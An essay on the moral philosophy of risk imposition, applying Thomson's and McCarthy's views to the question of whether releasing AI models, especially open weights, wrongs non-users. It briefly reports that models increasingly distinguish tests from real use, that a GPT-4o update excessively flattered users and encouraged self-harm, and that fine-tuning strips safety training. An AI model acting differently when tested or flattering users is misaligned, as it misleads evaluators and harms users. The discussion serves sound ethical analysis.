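# Whether releasing an AI model wrongs people who never use it, and how high a risk must be

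## Releasing a model, non-users and pure risk

The ethics of risk imposition is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. Releasing an artificial intelligence model is a recent case. A developer (usually a company, sometimes a university group or a collective of volunteers) trains a model that can write text, make images or operate software, and then makes it available to others. Some of those people use it to defraud strangers, break into computers or make sexual images of someone they know. The victims may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Many more people could have been harmed but were not, and most of them will never know they were at risk. Philosophers disagree over whether exposing someone to such a risk wrongs them when no harm follows, and over how high the risk must be before it does.

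### What a developer can still do after release

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and used to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of sharing a model into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar classification with examples. People could use the image generator Midjourney v7 only through its own application. Programmers could build Anthropic's Claude 4 into other software through an API, and could also fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5 (train it further on their own examples). Anyone could download Meta's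 Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

For people outside the transaction, the step from API to download matters most on this ladder. In a hosted release, the model runs on servers the developer controls, and every request passes through them. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, limit how many requests a customer sends and block a customer at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). It can also repair or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

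OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer can ship filters alongside open weights, but users can switch them off. Safety training inside the weights is somewhat harder to remove, but enough fine-tuning will undo it in any model, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for that purpose. If the developer releases a corrected version, it reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later, but that nobody can reverse an open release. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open models, so the point doesn't come only from opponents of open release. Hosting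 sites can still take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on running and sharing it.

The difference between hosted and downloadable models is easy to overstate. People still often get past the safeguards on hosted models, and a developer who can read a request may have little idea what the customer does with the answer. A hosted model's weights can also leak, as those of the image model Stable Diffusion did twelve days after its first, hosted release. A downloadable model, meanwhile, is useful only to people who can run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed for the largest Llama 3.1 model cost $200,000 or more, although small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. Openness also benefits non-users, because independent researchers can look for flaws and defenders of computer networks can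 run the model on their own machines.

Because releasing open weights is irreversible, a developer has to be right about the risks before publication. Nothing it learns afterward can change who already has the file, whereas a developer who hosts a model can respond to what the first weeks of use reveal and stop offering it if necessary. OpenAI tried to gain time by releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied the possible harms between releases.

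### Who the non-users are, and how harm reaches them

A non-user is someone who neither uses the model nor has agreed to its terms, but who could be harmed through it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar group, "non-interacting stakeholders", who do not directly or intentionally interact with the system. The group includes organisations, communities and society at large, as well as individuals. Whether someone is a non-user depends on the model. A woman who talks to a chatbot every day is still a non-user of the image generator that a stranger uses against her, and agreeing to the chatbot's terms does not change that. Most of the 499 publicly reported incidents in the study harmed non-interacting stakeholders, though sensational cases such as deepfakes probably get reported more often than dull ones.

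Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and each can harm people who never use the AI.

Malicious use is the most direct way that releasing a model can harm people who never use it. Fraudsters have used deepfakes to impersonate senior executives and cheat their companies, and others have made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. Several people may act between the model's release and the harm. For instance, one may remove the safeguards and upload the modified model, and another may download and use it. Because at least one of them means harm, it is open to dispute whether the developer or the misuser imposes the risk.

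A malfunction can harm people even when nobody intends it. Several incidents in the collection involve false information that a model made up and someone then presented in court. Li and colleagues attribute these incidents to both the model's fabrication and the user's failure to check it. The opposing party in such a case may be harmed without having used the model. Open release also creates problems of its own, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and a flaw in a popular base model carries over to all the products that other firms have built on it.

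Harm may also come through institutions or infrastructure that many people share. Several magazines closed their online submission pages after poor machine-written stories overwhelmed their editors. Writers who had never used a language model lost a place to send their work, though no one had singled them out. Effects on labour markets are another example. Such harms often build up from many uses, each innocent or nearly so, which makes them hard to trace to a given release. Incident databases record single events, so they tend to miss these harms.

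### Probability, gravity and the number of people exposed

A risk of harm has two components, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson observes in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that a one-in-ten chance of a bruise is very different from a one-in-ten chance of death. "High risk" can therefore mean a likely harm, a severe one, or some mixture of the two. Releasing a model will usually carry several risks, such as a near certainty of more junk mail and a remote possibility of a disabled hospital.

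Probability can be relative to a person's evidence, or it can be objective, meaning fixed by how things really are. The two differ in one of Thomson's examples. A man comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, because of a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted, the switch sends a small lightning flash through the house next door. The neighbour happens to be out of its path. On the man's evidence, the probability of hurting anyone was almost zero. But if the coincidences were already in place when he reached for the switch, the objective chance was high.

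Developers are often in a position similar to his. What a model can do is largely settled before its release, but the developer knows only what its tests have found. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. The objective chance of harm is then higher than the developer's evidence suggests. It can also be lower. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some of those models may have been unable to give such help. The risk on the evidence was still real, and the companies could act only on that kind of risk.

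The number of people exposed matters too. Suppose that a release gives each of the 100 people in a village a 1-in-100 chance of losing their savings to a scam, and that these chances are independent of one another. The individual risk, the probability that one given villager suffers the harm, is 1%. The group risk, here the probability that at least one of them does, is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63,

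or about 63%. Philosophers call this a case of distributed risk: somebody will probably get hurt, though each person taken alone will probably be fine. Now suppose instead that all the villagers keep their savings at one bank, and that there is a 1-in-100 chance of a single attack that empties every account. Each villager's risk is still 1%, and the expected number of victims is still one. But the probability that anyone at all suffers has fallen from 63% to 1%, while the probability that everyone does has risen from practically nothing to 1%. A figure for group risk therefore means little until one says how many victims it refers to and whether their fates hang together. The second version is the closer model for a flaw in shared software.

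### The sleeper and the revolver

Most exposures of non-users to risk do not lead to harm. A fraudster who could have cloned one man's voice clones somebody else's instead, and the first man never finds out. Philosophers use a simpler case to ask whether anyone has wronged him. A puts one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. B sleeps on, feels no fear and never learns what happened. This is a pure risk, one that causes no harm and that the person exposed never knows about.

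Almost everyone agrees that A acted wrongly, but it is hard to say why, because the usual explanations don't apply. B has no injury or bad memory, and his life continues exactly as it would have if A had stayed at home. Yet A seems to have wronged B in particular. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points to several signs that A infringed a right. No amount of pleasure that A or others got from the game could justify what A did. B or a bystander could permissibly have used even extreme force to prevent it. And without a strong reason or excuse, A could fairly be punished for it.

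One possible answer is that the risk itself harmed B. Smith notes that some philosophers think exposure to risk frustrates a person's interests or diminishes his autonomy even when nothing comes of it. Thomson is unpersuaded. She grants that people would rather have a bruise than a small chance of death, but says this does not make the chance of death a harm. If she is correct, either B has a right against the risk itself, or A acted wrongly without infringing any right of B's. Such a right could be against any risk (the Risk Thesis) or only against high risks (the High-Risk Thesis).

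The example also bears on the two readings of probability. Once the cylinder had stopped with an empty chamber in the firing position, B was in no physical danger from that pull of the trigger. But A did not know this, and B's safety does not excuse him. Whether A acted wrongly therefore seems to depend on the evidence he had. Similarly, a developer who publishes a model without testing it could hardly defend itself by saying that the model turned out to be harmless.

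In other respects, a release is unlike the revolver case. A has no worthwhile purpose, aims at one person, and needs nobody's help to harm that person. A developer generally has something useful to offer and no particular victim in view, and where the danger is misuse, the harm depends on a stranger's decision. These differences may well excuse the developer, but that has to be argued for, and pointing out that nobody got hurt is not enough.

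### Claims, and what it takes to wrong someone

Thomson borrows the term "claim" from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to say exactly what B might have been denied. A claim is a right in the strictest sense. X has a claim against Y that *p* if and only if Y has a duty toward X that Y fulfills exactly when *p* is true. If A owns a piece of land, A has a claim against B that B stay off it, so B owes it to A to stay off.

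Every claim is against somebody. If A owns land, A's claim that B stay off it is a claim against B, and A has no claim against a passer-by that B stay off. Suppose a fraudster uses a released model. A non-user has a claim against the fraudster that he not defraud her, but it does not follow that she has a claim against the developer that the fraudster not defraud her. Any claim she has against the developer must concern something the developer itself does or fails to do, and the obvious candidate is exposing her to the risk of fraud.

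A person infringes a claim by failing to give its holder what the claim is a claim to, and violates it if they ought not to have done so. Someone who crosses a neighbour's field without permission to save a drowning child infringes the neighbour's claim but does not violate it. Someone who crosses it just to save two minutes probably does both. Thomson uses the verb "to wrong" only for violations, so on her usage an act can be wrong without wronging anyone, if it is wrong for some reason other than a claim.

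Someone who infringes a claim, even justifiably, should ask the holder's permission beforehand where possible and, where it was not possible, compensate for any harm or loss the infringement causes. Either duty would be hard for a developer to meet. It cannot ask everyone its model might affect. To compensate victims, it would have to know who they were and which model had harmed them, and developers of open-weight models, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, cannot trace misuse back to its source. Whether non-users have a claim in the first place therefore matters a good deal. Does releasing a model impose risks on non-users, and if so, which of those impositions wrong them?

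## Thomson's view that risking can be wrong without infringing a right

Thomson thought that imposing a risk on someone can be wrong without wronging that person. She doubted both the Risk Thesis and the High-Risk Thesis, although philosophers who write about risk usually take these theses from chapter 9 of her book *The Realm of Rights*. In the same few pages, she explained why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping person, and why a more ordinary act of carelessness is wrong, without appealing to a claim against being put at risk.

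### The Harm Thesis and the log

The chapter contains three proposals about the claims that one person, X, holds against another, Y:

- Harm Thesis: If Y causes X harm, Y infringes a claim of X's.
- Risk Thesis: If Y puts X at risk of harm, however slightly, Y infringes a claim of X's.
- High-Risk Thesis: If Y puts X at high risk of harm, Y infringes a claim of X's.

Thomson accepts a strong form of the Harm Thesis. In a second version of her light-switch case, the neighbour is standing in the path of the flash, which burns him badly. She holds that the man who flipped the switch infringed the neighbour's claim, although nobody could have foreseen the burn and the man was not at fault. If an onlooker knew what the switch would do, it would be odd for her to tell the man that he ought not to flip it if she warns him but may if she keeps quiet. As Thomson uses "ought", what he ought to do depends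 on what will in fact happen and on what else is at stake. He may flip the switch to save five lives if the neighbour's burn would be very minor, but not if it would seriously and permanently disable the neighbour.

Someone who throws a log into a road therefore infringes the claim of a walker who later trips over it and breaks an arm. Thomson then considers a case without injury, which she calls LOG (NO HARM). D is clearing his land beside a highway and throws a log into the road, not caring where it goes. C, who walks along the road to work every morning, sees the log in time and doesn't trip. C is unharmed, so he has no complaint under the Harm Thesis, yet D seems to have acted wrongly. The Risk Thesis would easily explain this, because C would have a claim against being put at risk, and D would have infringed it without a good enough reason. Thomson admits that moral theorists would be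 better off if the thesis were true.

### Her doubts about the other two theses

One way to argue for the Risk Thesis is to derive it from the Harm Thesis. On Thomson's definition, Y causes X to be at a disadvantage if Y makes it probable that X will get something it would be bad for X to get. If causing a disadvantage were itself a way of causing harm, anyone who imposed a risk would be causing harm, and the Harm Thesis would already give the person exposed a claim. Thomson denies that causing a disadvantage is itself a way of causing harm. She can find no harm that D has caused C, however much C would have preferred a clear road. Even if she were wrong about this, the argument would cover only acts that make a harm probable, and most impositions of risk don't do that. The Risk Thesis could still be true, but it would need other support.

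Thomson's main worry about the Risk Thesis is how many claims it would create. C walks along the road daily, and E and F do so sometimes. G is in Hong Kong and would be in danger only if he changed his plans, flew in and walked along that stretch of highway, but he might have done so. The Risk Thesis therefore implies that D has infringed a claim of G's, and a claim of every other person in the universe who could have got to the highway and tripped. Thomson remarks only that we might well prefer a theory of rights that avoids this result, which falls well short of refuting the thesis. A theorist who doesn't mind trivial infringements can keep it, as McCarthy does in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) by letting very small benefits justify them.

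McCarthy also reports an argument from one of Thomson's earlier essays, "Some Questions about Government Regulation of Behavior". Infringing a claim normally creates a duty to compensate its holder, but people exposed to a risk that didn't harm them are hardly ever owed anything. This argument applies to C as much as to G, so pointing out that C was in more danger isn't enough to answer it.

The High-Risk Thesis would rule out G's claim, and perhaps E's and F's as well. But Thomson asks how high a risk has to be, and whether D imposed a high risk on C, who passes every morning, but not on E, who passes now and then. She also doubts that there is anything definite to measure. In Russian roulette the harm is death, and its probability is the number of bullets divided by the number of chambers. But the log could have made C fall and bruise himself, break an arm, or break his neck and die. Thomson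 concludes that there is no such thing as *the* harm D risked, and hence no such thing as the size of the risk he imposed on C.

That conclusion seems too quick. C faced several possible harms, and McCarthy proposes weighing each by its probability and adding up the results. The total for a log would be a rough estimate, but it would still be a size.

According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek objects that the objective probability of an event depends heavily on how one describes the risk. D's log contributes both to the chance that somebody stumbles on this road this year and to the far smaller chance that C breaks his neck on it tomorrow morning, so whether the risk counts as high depends on which description is used. Oberdiek proposes assessing the risk from the evidence available to the person acting, and requiring that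 person to describe it in a way he could justify to others.

### Why roulette and log throwing are wrong all the same

Thomson explains the roulette case by saying that the shooter imposed a high risk of harm on the sleeper and that nothing in the circumstances made this permissible. She reasons that since giving someone a good chance of a benefit can make an act permissible even if no benefit follows, giving someone a high chance of harm can make an act impermissible even if no harm follows. Neither explanation relies on a claim against risk. McCarthy tentatively reads her as thinking that a theory of rights doesn't have to explain risk imposition at all.

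The question of how high a risk must be to count as high is less of a problem for Thomson's own view, even though that view may seem to rely on the same vague notion. A right against high risks requires a line between the people whose right has been infringed and everyone else. Her view doesn't need that line, because a reason against an act can get stronger as the risk rises.

Two difficulties remain for Thomson's view. For the first, McCarthy imagines someone firing at a person with a revolver that has a million chambers and a single bullet. He compares this with a Sunday drive that imposes the same one-in-a-million risk of death on someone living by the road. Many people would condemn the shooter but not the driver. The size of the risk can't explain this difference, so Thomson would have to add something, perhaps about the shooter's intentions.

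The other difficulty for Thomson is explaining why self-defence would be permissible. Smith thinks the sleeper or a bystander could use extreme force to stop the shooter, and counts this as a sign that firing would infringe a right. Thomson has explained why the shooter ought not to fire, but the fact that someone ought not to do something does not always justify using force to stop them.

She explains the log differently. Although C passes every day, the probability that he would be harmed cannot have been very great, and for E, F and G it was lower still. She therefore thinks it implausible that the risk to C made D's act wrong. In her view, it matters most that throwing logs into the public highway is illegal. Risk is part of the reason for having that law. Most single logs endanger nobody, but if people were generally free to dump debris in the road, everyone's risk would rise dramatically.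 The law also keeps traffic moving and prevents an eyesore, among other purposes. Thomson compares it with the rule that forbids her neighbour to leave garbage on the sidewalk in front of her house except on Wednesdays, when the town collects it.

To show how much depends on the law, Thomson supposes instead that D's town has marked off a stretch of highway, preferably one that few people use, and given residents the legal privilege of dumping debris there. D throws his log onto that stretch, and C still chooses to walk there every day. Thomson says that D does nothing wrong. C may be in as much danger as before, or more if other residents also dump debris, but he has no claim against that danger and D has broken no rule.

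Thomson notes that D is also careless, but she sets this aside. She separates whether an act is wrong from whether the agent is at fault. The man whose light switch sends a flash through an empty part of the house next door is blameless, but if the coincidences were already in place, he imposed a high risk on his neighbour, and Thomson thinks he ought not to have flipped the switch. She considers it rational for him to shudder when he learns how nearly he burned someone, unlike a neurotic who shudders because it was logically possible that a very thin baby was under his doormat. Many readers will feel that D's not caring where the logs land is most of what is wrong with his conduct, and they could feel this even if the town had no law on logs.

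### The stove

In "Imposing Risks", an essay in her collection *Rights, Restitution, and Risk* (1986), Thomson had discussed an accident much like the light switch case. She turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She says that she ought not to have caused the death, and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove.

Zimmerman argues in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006) that the two statements cannot both be true, although each sounds right by itself. She caused the death by turning on the stove, and she could not have turned it on without causing the death. Zimmerman accepts that she was permitted to turn on the stove, so he rejects the claim that she ought not to have caused the death.

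The Means Principle for Claims, which Thomson sets out in *The Realm of Rights*, supports the opposite conclusion. If X has a claim that Y not do one thing, and Y would do it by doing another, then X has at least as strong a claim that Y not do the other. The neighbour has a claim that she not cause his death, and turning on the stove would cause it. He therefore has at least as strong a claim that she not turn on the stove, and wanting a hot meal is hardly a sufficient reason to infringe it. By this reasoning, turning on the stove was not permissible after all. Thomson later treats the light switch in the same way, so her later view and Zimmerman's both avoid the conflict, each by giving up a different part of what she had said.

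Zimmerman's choice fits a more general view that he defends in a later book, *Living with Uncertainty*. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that, to a first approximation, the view is that a person's overall obligation is always to choose the prospectively best option, meaning the one that is most reasonable for that person to choose from the moral point of view. Applying this view to rights leads Zimmerman to hold that people violate our rights by imposing risks on us, and not by harming us as such, which is nearly the reverse of Thomson's position.

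Suppose that a developer tests a model thoroughly, finds nothing alarming and releases it, and the model then causes a stranger's death in a way nobody could have predicted. On Thomson's later view, the developer infringed the stranger's claim and ought not to have released the model, though it was not at fault. On Zimmerman's view, the release was permissible if it was the most reasonable choice on the evidence. Zimmerman's view is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because the developer has only its evidence to go on. Negligence in law also depends on what a person had reason to know before acting. Another Jotwell review gives the example of someone who flips a switch with no reason to know that the wiring is bad, and so injures a neighbour. Flipping the switch was unjustified on the actual facts, but it was not negligent.

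Thomson's view better explains why the stranger's family may reasonably think afterward that the developer owes them something, even though its tests found no problems. She treats compensation as a complicated matter in which fault is relevant but not conclusive, and she doesn't say that the developer must always pay.

### Putting a developer in D's place

Suppose D is a developer who throws a model's weights into the road. C stands for people whom common kinds of misuse can easily reach, such as a clerk who approves payments over the telephone or a teenager whose classmates have plenty of photographs of her. E and F stand for people who are only occasionally in such situations. G would be someone with no telephone, bank account or pictures online, though even he may depend on a hospital whose computers somebody could attack.

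The comparison somewhat weakens Thomson's worry about G. His claim looked silly because he was on another continent and would have had to fly in to trip over the log, but a fraudster who has downloaded a voice-cloning model can telephone someone in Hong Kong. The Risk Thesis still gives nearly everyone alive a claim against the developer, though the risk to them no longer depends on an unlikely journey. This may still seem excessive, because most of these claims would be against extremely small risks.

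Her questions about the High-Risk Thesis, however, become more difficult to answer. The outcomes of a release can range from junk mail to a disabled hospital, so it is even harder than in the log example to name *the* harm that the developer risks. A developer can test for one dangerous ability at a time, but must still decide how to combine the resulting estimates.

On Thomson's positive view, an upload could be wrong because it imposes a high risk on someone without sufficient reason, or because it breaks a law. A general-purpose model will seldom impose such a risk on any particular person, but a specialised one might. If someone trains an image model on photographs of one woman to make sexual pictures of her, and posts it where her acquaintances will find it, the case is close to Russian roulette. As for the law, one more model may add very little to C's danger, but a general freedom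 to publish any model could add a great deal. That would give a legislature the same kind of reason to restrict publication that a town has to forbid dumping logs.

The developer doesn't wrong the people it merely exposes to risk in either case, because they had no claim against the exposure. So the developer doesn't owe it to them to ask permission beforehand or to compensate them for having been at risk.

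The people whom the release actually harms did have a claim under the Harm Thesis. Thomson also thinks that one person can cause a harm through another's voluntary act, so the fact that someone misused the model would not by itself show that the developer didn't cause the harm. If she is right, a developer about to release a model to millions of people may be almost certain to infringe somebody's claim, though it cannot say whose. By the Means Principle, those people, whoever they turn out to be, have a claim that the developer not release the model. The release may still be permissible if it does enough good, but the light-switch case suggests that it would take a great deal of good to outweigh grave harms. Thomson's rejection of the Risk Thesis therefore leaves developers less free than it seems to, because it rules out only the claims of people who were put at risk but not harmed.

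### Where no law forbids the upload

Most countries have no law against publishing the weights of most models. If a lawful release puts no individual at high risk and harms nobody, Thomson's view seems to imply that the release was not wrong, however careless the developer was.

Her example of the town gives this only limited support. The town deliberately chose a particular stretch of road and granted people the privilege of dumping there, and C could have taken another route. When a legislature has never considered open-weight models, no public body has weighed the danger to non-users, who have no way to avoid it. One can agree with Thomson about a permission that a town gave on purpose and still deny that the absence of a law has the same effect.

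Another natural objection is that if the danger of general dumping is a good reason to pass a law, it also seems a good reason not to dump before the law is passed. Thomson could reply that D's restraint would achieve almost nothing, because the road is dangerous anyway if his neighbours go on dumping, and his one log hardly matters if they don't. Once there is a law, everyone can expect others to hold back, and D can fairly be asked to do his share. This reply fits garbage collection well, since nothing was wrong with putting the bags out on a Tuesday until the town settled on Wednesdays. It is less convincing when a single act can do serious damage on its own.

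Another problem is that the law of one place may protect only the people who live there. Thomson had a single town in mind, so she did not need to decide which places' laws count. Most people who use a town's highway presumably live nearby and can complain to the council. But a developer can lawfully upload a model in one country and put people at risk in a hundred others, including some where the same upload would be a crime. If only the law of its home country counts, the developer could avoid acting wrongly by moving, but if the laws of all the affected countries count, the strictest would govern everyone.

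This dependence on law is a defect when her view is applied to new technology, which usually arrives before any legislation about it. Where a law does exist, the dependence is a strength, because D cannot excuse himself by showing that the road was empty that morning, and a developer bound by a general rule could not excuse a breach by showing that its model turned out to be harmless. To condemn a reckless release that breaks no law and harms no one, a philosopher would have to count carelessness itself as a wrong or hold that non-users have a claim against being put at risk.

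### One log and many copies

The log stays in one place, where C can see it and D can come back to remove it. A hosted model is a little like this, because its developer can withdraw it. Publishing a downloadable model is closer to leaving out a free supply of logs for anyone who wants to throw one at someone, because people copy the model and pass it on, and those it is later used against may have no warning.

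Thomson's explanation of the log case depends on the fact that throwing one log hardly affects anyone's safety, whereas a general freedom to throw logs would greatly reduce it. This difference may disappear with a new and capable model, because a single upload enables a great many people to do the dangerous thing and so can have the kind of effect Thomson expects from a change in the law.

Some invented figures show how much copying matters. Suppose that D's log gives each of ten regular walkers a 1-in-10,000 chance of injury. The expected number of injuries is

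10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001.

Now suppose that a model gives each of 100 million people the same 1-in-10,000 chance of an equally bad injury. The expected number is

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000.

Thomson considers C, E, F and G one at a time. On that approach the log and the model look the same, because no individual faces a higher risk in one case than in the other. If the total risk across people matters, the upload could be wrong because of the risk it imposes, as roulette is, whether or not a law forbids it.

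Whether Thomson's point about logs applies to a release depends on which other models are available. If people can already download several equally capable models, releasing one more is like throwing a log onto a road covered with them. Its marginal risk (the risk it adds to what existing technology already makes possible) is small, and only a rule that bound every developer would make much difference, as Thomson says of logs. But the developer who first publishes a model with a new dangerous ability increases the danger to everyone else even if no other developer follows.

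## The view that every imposed risk infringes a right

In his 1997 article, McCarthy uses much of Thomson's own theory of rights to defend the Risk Thesis, the view that people have a claim against every risk that others impose on them. If the thesis is right, a reckless release can wrong non-users even when it breaks no law and harms nobody.

The obvious problem with the Risk Thesis is that almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. A man who makes toast could start a fire that kills his neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against that risk, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then the man may not make toast. By the same reasoning, nobody may drive or cook. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. According to *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University project description, Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1974, and Peter Railton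 later took it as a reason to doubt that there is a right against risk.

Someone who believes in such a right can respond in two ways. One is to set a threshold, as in the High-Risk Thesis, below which risks infringe no right. The other, which McCarthy chooses, is to admit that even the man with the toaster infringes a right, but deny that infringing a right is always wrong, and hold the infringer liable for compensation instead.

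### How much good an infringement needs

McCarthy argues for the Risk Thesis on the grounds that it explains a lot. Two people could agree about which acts are permissible in every situation and still disagree about which rights people have. He thinks they disagree about which list of rights best explains the judgments they share. So the Risk Thesis should be judged by how well it explains what people already believe about risk, including when one needs consent, when one may use force in self-defence and when one owes compensation.

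McCarthy first has to show that rights are not absolute. Suppose a man suddenly needs a small dose of a drug to stay alive. His neighbour has plenty but is away on holiday, so the man takes what he needs, which is surely permissible. Someone who thinks rights are absolute could say that the neighbour only had a right against *impermissible* taking, but then the right explains nothing, because we must know whether the taking was permissible before we know whether the right applied. They could instead write an exception for emergencies into the right. McCarthy, following Thomson, objects that the man owes his neighbour something for the drug afterwards, and would not if the neighbour had had no right to it at the time. The debt is a sign that the man infringed a right, though justifiably.

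An infringement is justified, roughly, when the good that comes of it sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. Taking the drug for a little pleasure would have been wrong, and so would taking it to save one's life if the owner needed it to save his own. Some burdens may be so great that no amount of good would justify imposing them. McCarthy doesn't say how much good is sufficient, except that it probably has to be much greater than the burden, and that perhaps at least one person has to gain more than the right-holder loses.

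For a risk, the burden is McCarthy's total of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability:

burden = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

On this view, a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred-unit harm, or a certain harm of one unit. A greater burden needs a stronger justification. An ordinary drive burdens each person nearby so little that the pleasure of driving justifies it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured passenger to hospital. In normal circumstances, no good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

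On this view, only expected consequences matter, so two equally risky acts are equally permissible even if only one of them injures someone. McCarthy therefore gives up the Harm Thesis as a separate right. If people had a right against being harmed as well as a right against having risks imposed on them, anyone injured by a risky act could demand compensation twice. He doesn't think he loses anything by giving up the thesis, since knowingly harming someone is imposing a risk of harm with a probability of one.

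The Risk Thesis also helps explain self-defence, which was difficult for Thomson. McCarthy suggests that people may use proportionate force against impermissible infringements of rights, though not against other wrongs such as rudeness. Shooting at a sleeper impermissibly infringes his right against risk, because there is no good reason to do it. A neighbour who turns on his gas stove also infringes a right, but permissibly, so nobody may use force to stop him.

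### The pond and the river

McCarthy's best-known case is about getting rid of a toxic chemical. The owner can dispose of it quite safely, but that is expensive. He could instead dump it in a pond, which would put one neighbour at risk, or pour it into a river with a million people downstream. In Smith's retelling the neighbour would face a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, and each person downstream a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. (McCarthy's own figure for the pond is 1 in 100,000, and his harm is death.)

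If the risks downstream are independent, the probability that the river option harms at least one person is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.632,

or 63.2%, which Smith gives as about 64%. The expected number of victims is

river: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

pond: 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.001.

The river is a thousand times worse by that measure, whether or not the risks are independent. But if 1 in 1,000 counts as a high risk and 1 in 1,000,000 does not, the High-Risk Thesis implies that dumping the chemical in the pond infringes the neighbour's right, while dumping it in the river infringes nobody's. As far as rights go, the owner should then use the river. McCarthy finds this backwards. He thinks that if using the pond is impermissible, using the river must be too, and the natural explanation is that the rights of a million people somehow add up to a stronger constraint, which is possible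 only if each person has such a right.

This is a good argument against drawing a line, but it needs more than the Risk Thesis. Smith states the thesis's verdict as a count of a million infringements against one, and counting can't be quite right. If a weaker chemical gave each person downstream a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm, the river would still involve a million infringements, but the expected number of victims would be 0.000001, far below the pond's 0.001, and the river would be the sensible choice. One has to add up the burdens, not just count the people who bear them. Whether a theory of rights may do that is a separate question, on which contractualists (who judge an act by the complaints individuals could make against it) often disagree with McCarthy. He concedes that aggregation is poorly understood and that the case is not decisive.

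His other objection to the High-Risk Thesis is that once smaller risks need less justification, a line between high and low risks explains nothing more.

### Whether a wish for toast can outweigh a right

Smith thinks McCarthy's solution makes it too easy to justify infringing a right. The chance that a toaster kills the man next door is tiny, perhaps one in billions, but the benefit of using it is tiny too, since the bread can be eaten untoasted. If a preference for toast can justify infringing a right, the right must be very weak. Smith, who cites Fei Song for this objection, points out that it doesn't assume that rights are absolute. One can agree that a man may take someone else's drug to save his life and still deny that anybody may infringe a right for a small pleasure.

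McCarthy considers the related worry that people will stop respecting rights if philosophers find them everywhere, and he suspects the opposite. He says people don't take risks to others seriously enough, especially very small risks to very many people, and that recognising a right against such risks might help. A theory of rights doesn't tell people when to accuse each other in everyday life, so accepting the Risk Thesis doesn't commit anyone to complaining about trivial risks, such as those from a neighbour's toaster. He also wonders whether the dislike of trivial infringements is just left over from the belief that rights are absolute.

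These replies don't fully answer Smith's point, which is about what a right is, not how people will behave. A defender of McCarthy could make a better reply by pointing out how small the loss is. For a neighbour with forty years left, a one-in-a-billion chance of death reduces his expected life by about 1.3 seconds. Perhaps a claim against losing so little should give way to an activity as ordinary as making breakfast.

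But most rights seem to have more weight than the burden that infringing them puts on the right-holder. Someone who crosses a field without permission to save two minutes may do the owner no harm, yet many people would say she wronged him. McCarthy's right against risk is unusual because its weight shrinks in proportion to the burden, until almost any benefit outweighs it. A defender could answer that a walker can go round the field, whereas nobody can live without putting others at some risk, and that neighbours with toasters endanger one another about equally. That answer seems right about toasters, but it helps a developer less, because a developer could often choose a safer kind of release and the people it endangers don't endanger it in return.

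The Stockholm project description criticizes McCarthy's formula on different grounds. It holds that the strength of a right should depend on how much its holder values what the right protects, and that attitudes to risk are evidence of this. A cautious person may mind a small chance of ruin far more than the expected harm would suggest, and the formula doesn't account for this. The description also raises the practical difficulty that other people usually can't know how strong her interest is. A developer can't survey everyone's attitude to the risk of fraud, though it could safely assume that many people would rather not risk their savings.

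### Paying people for being at risk

Thomson argued that people who come through a risk unharmed are hardly ever owed anything, which is strange if someone has infringed their rights. McCarthy replies that they may already have received compensation.

If one person imposes on another a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, the imposer could compensate her by paying $10 at once, provided she cares only about the expected sum. McCarthy calls this the Direct Payment Rule. Alternatively, the imposer could guarantee to pay her $100 if the loss occurs and nothing if it doesn't. This also compensates her for the risk, because she ends up no worse off either way. This is the Natural Lottery Rule, and it looks just like the ordinary practice of paying people for actual injuries.

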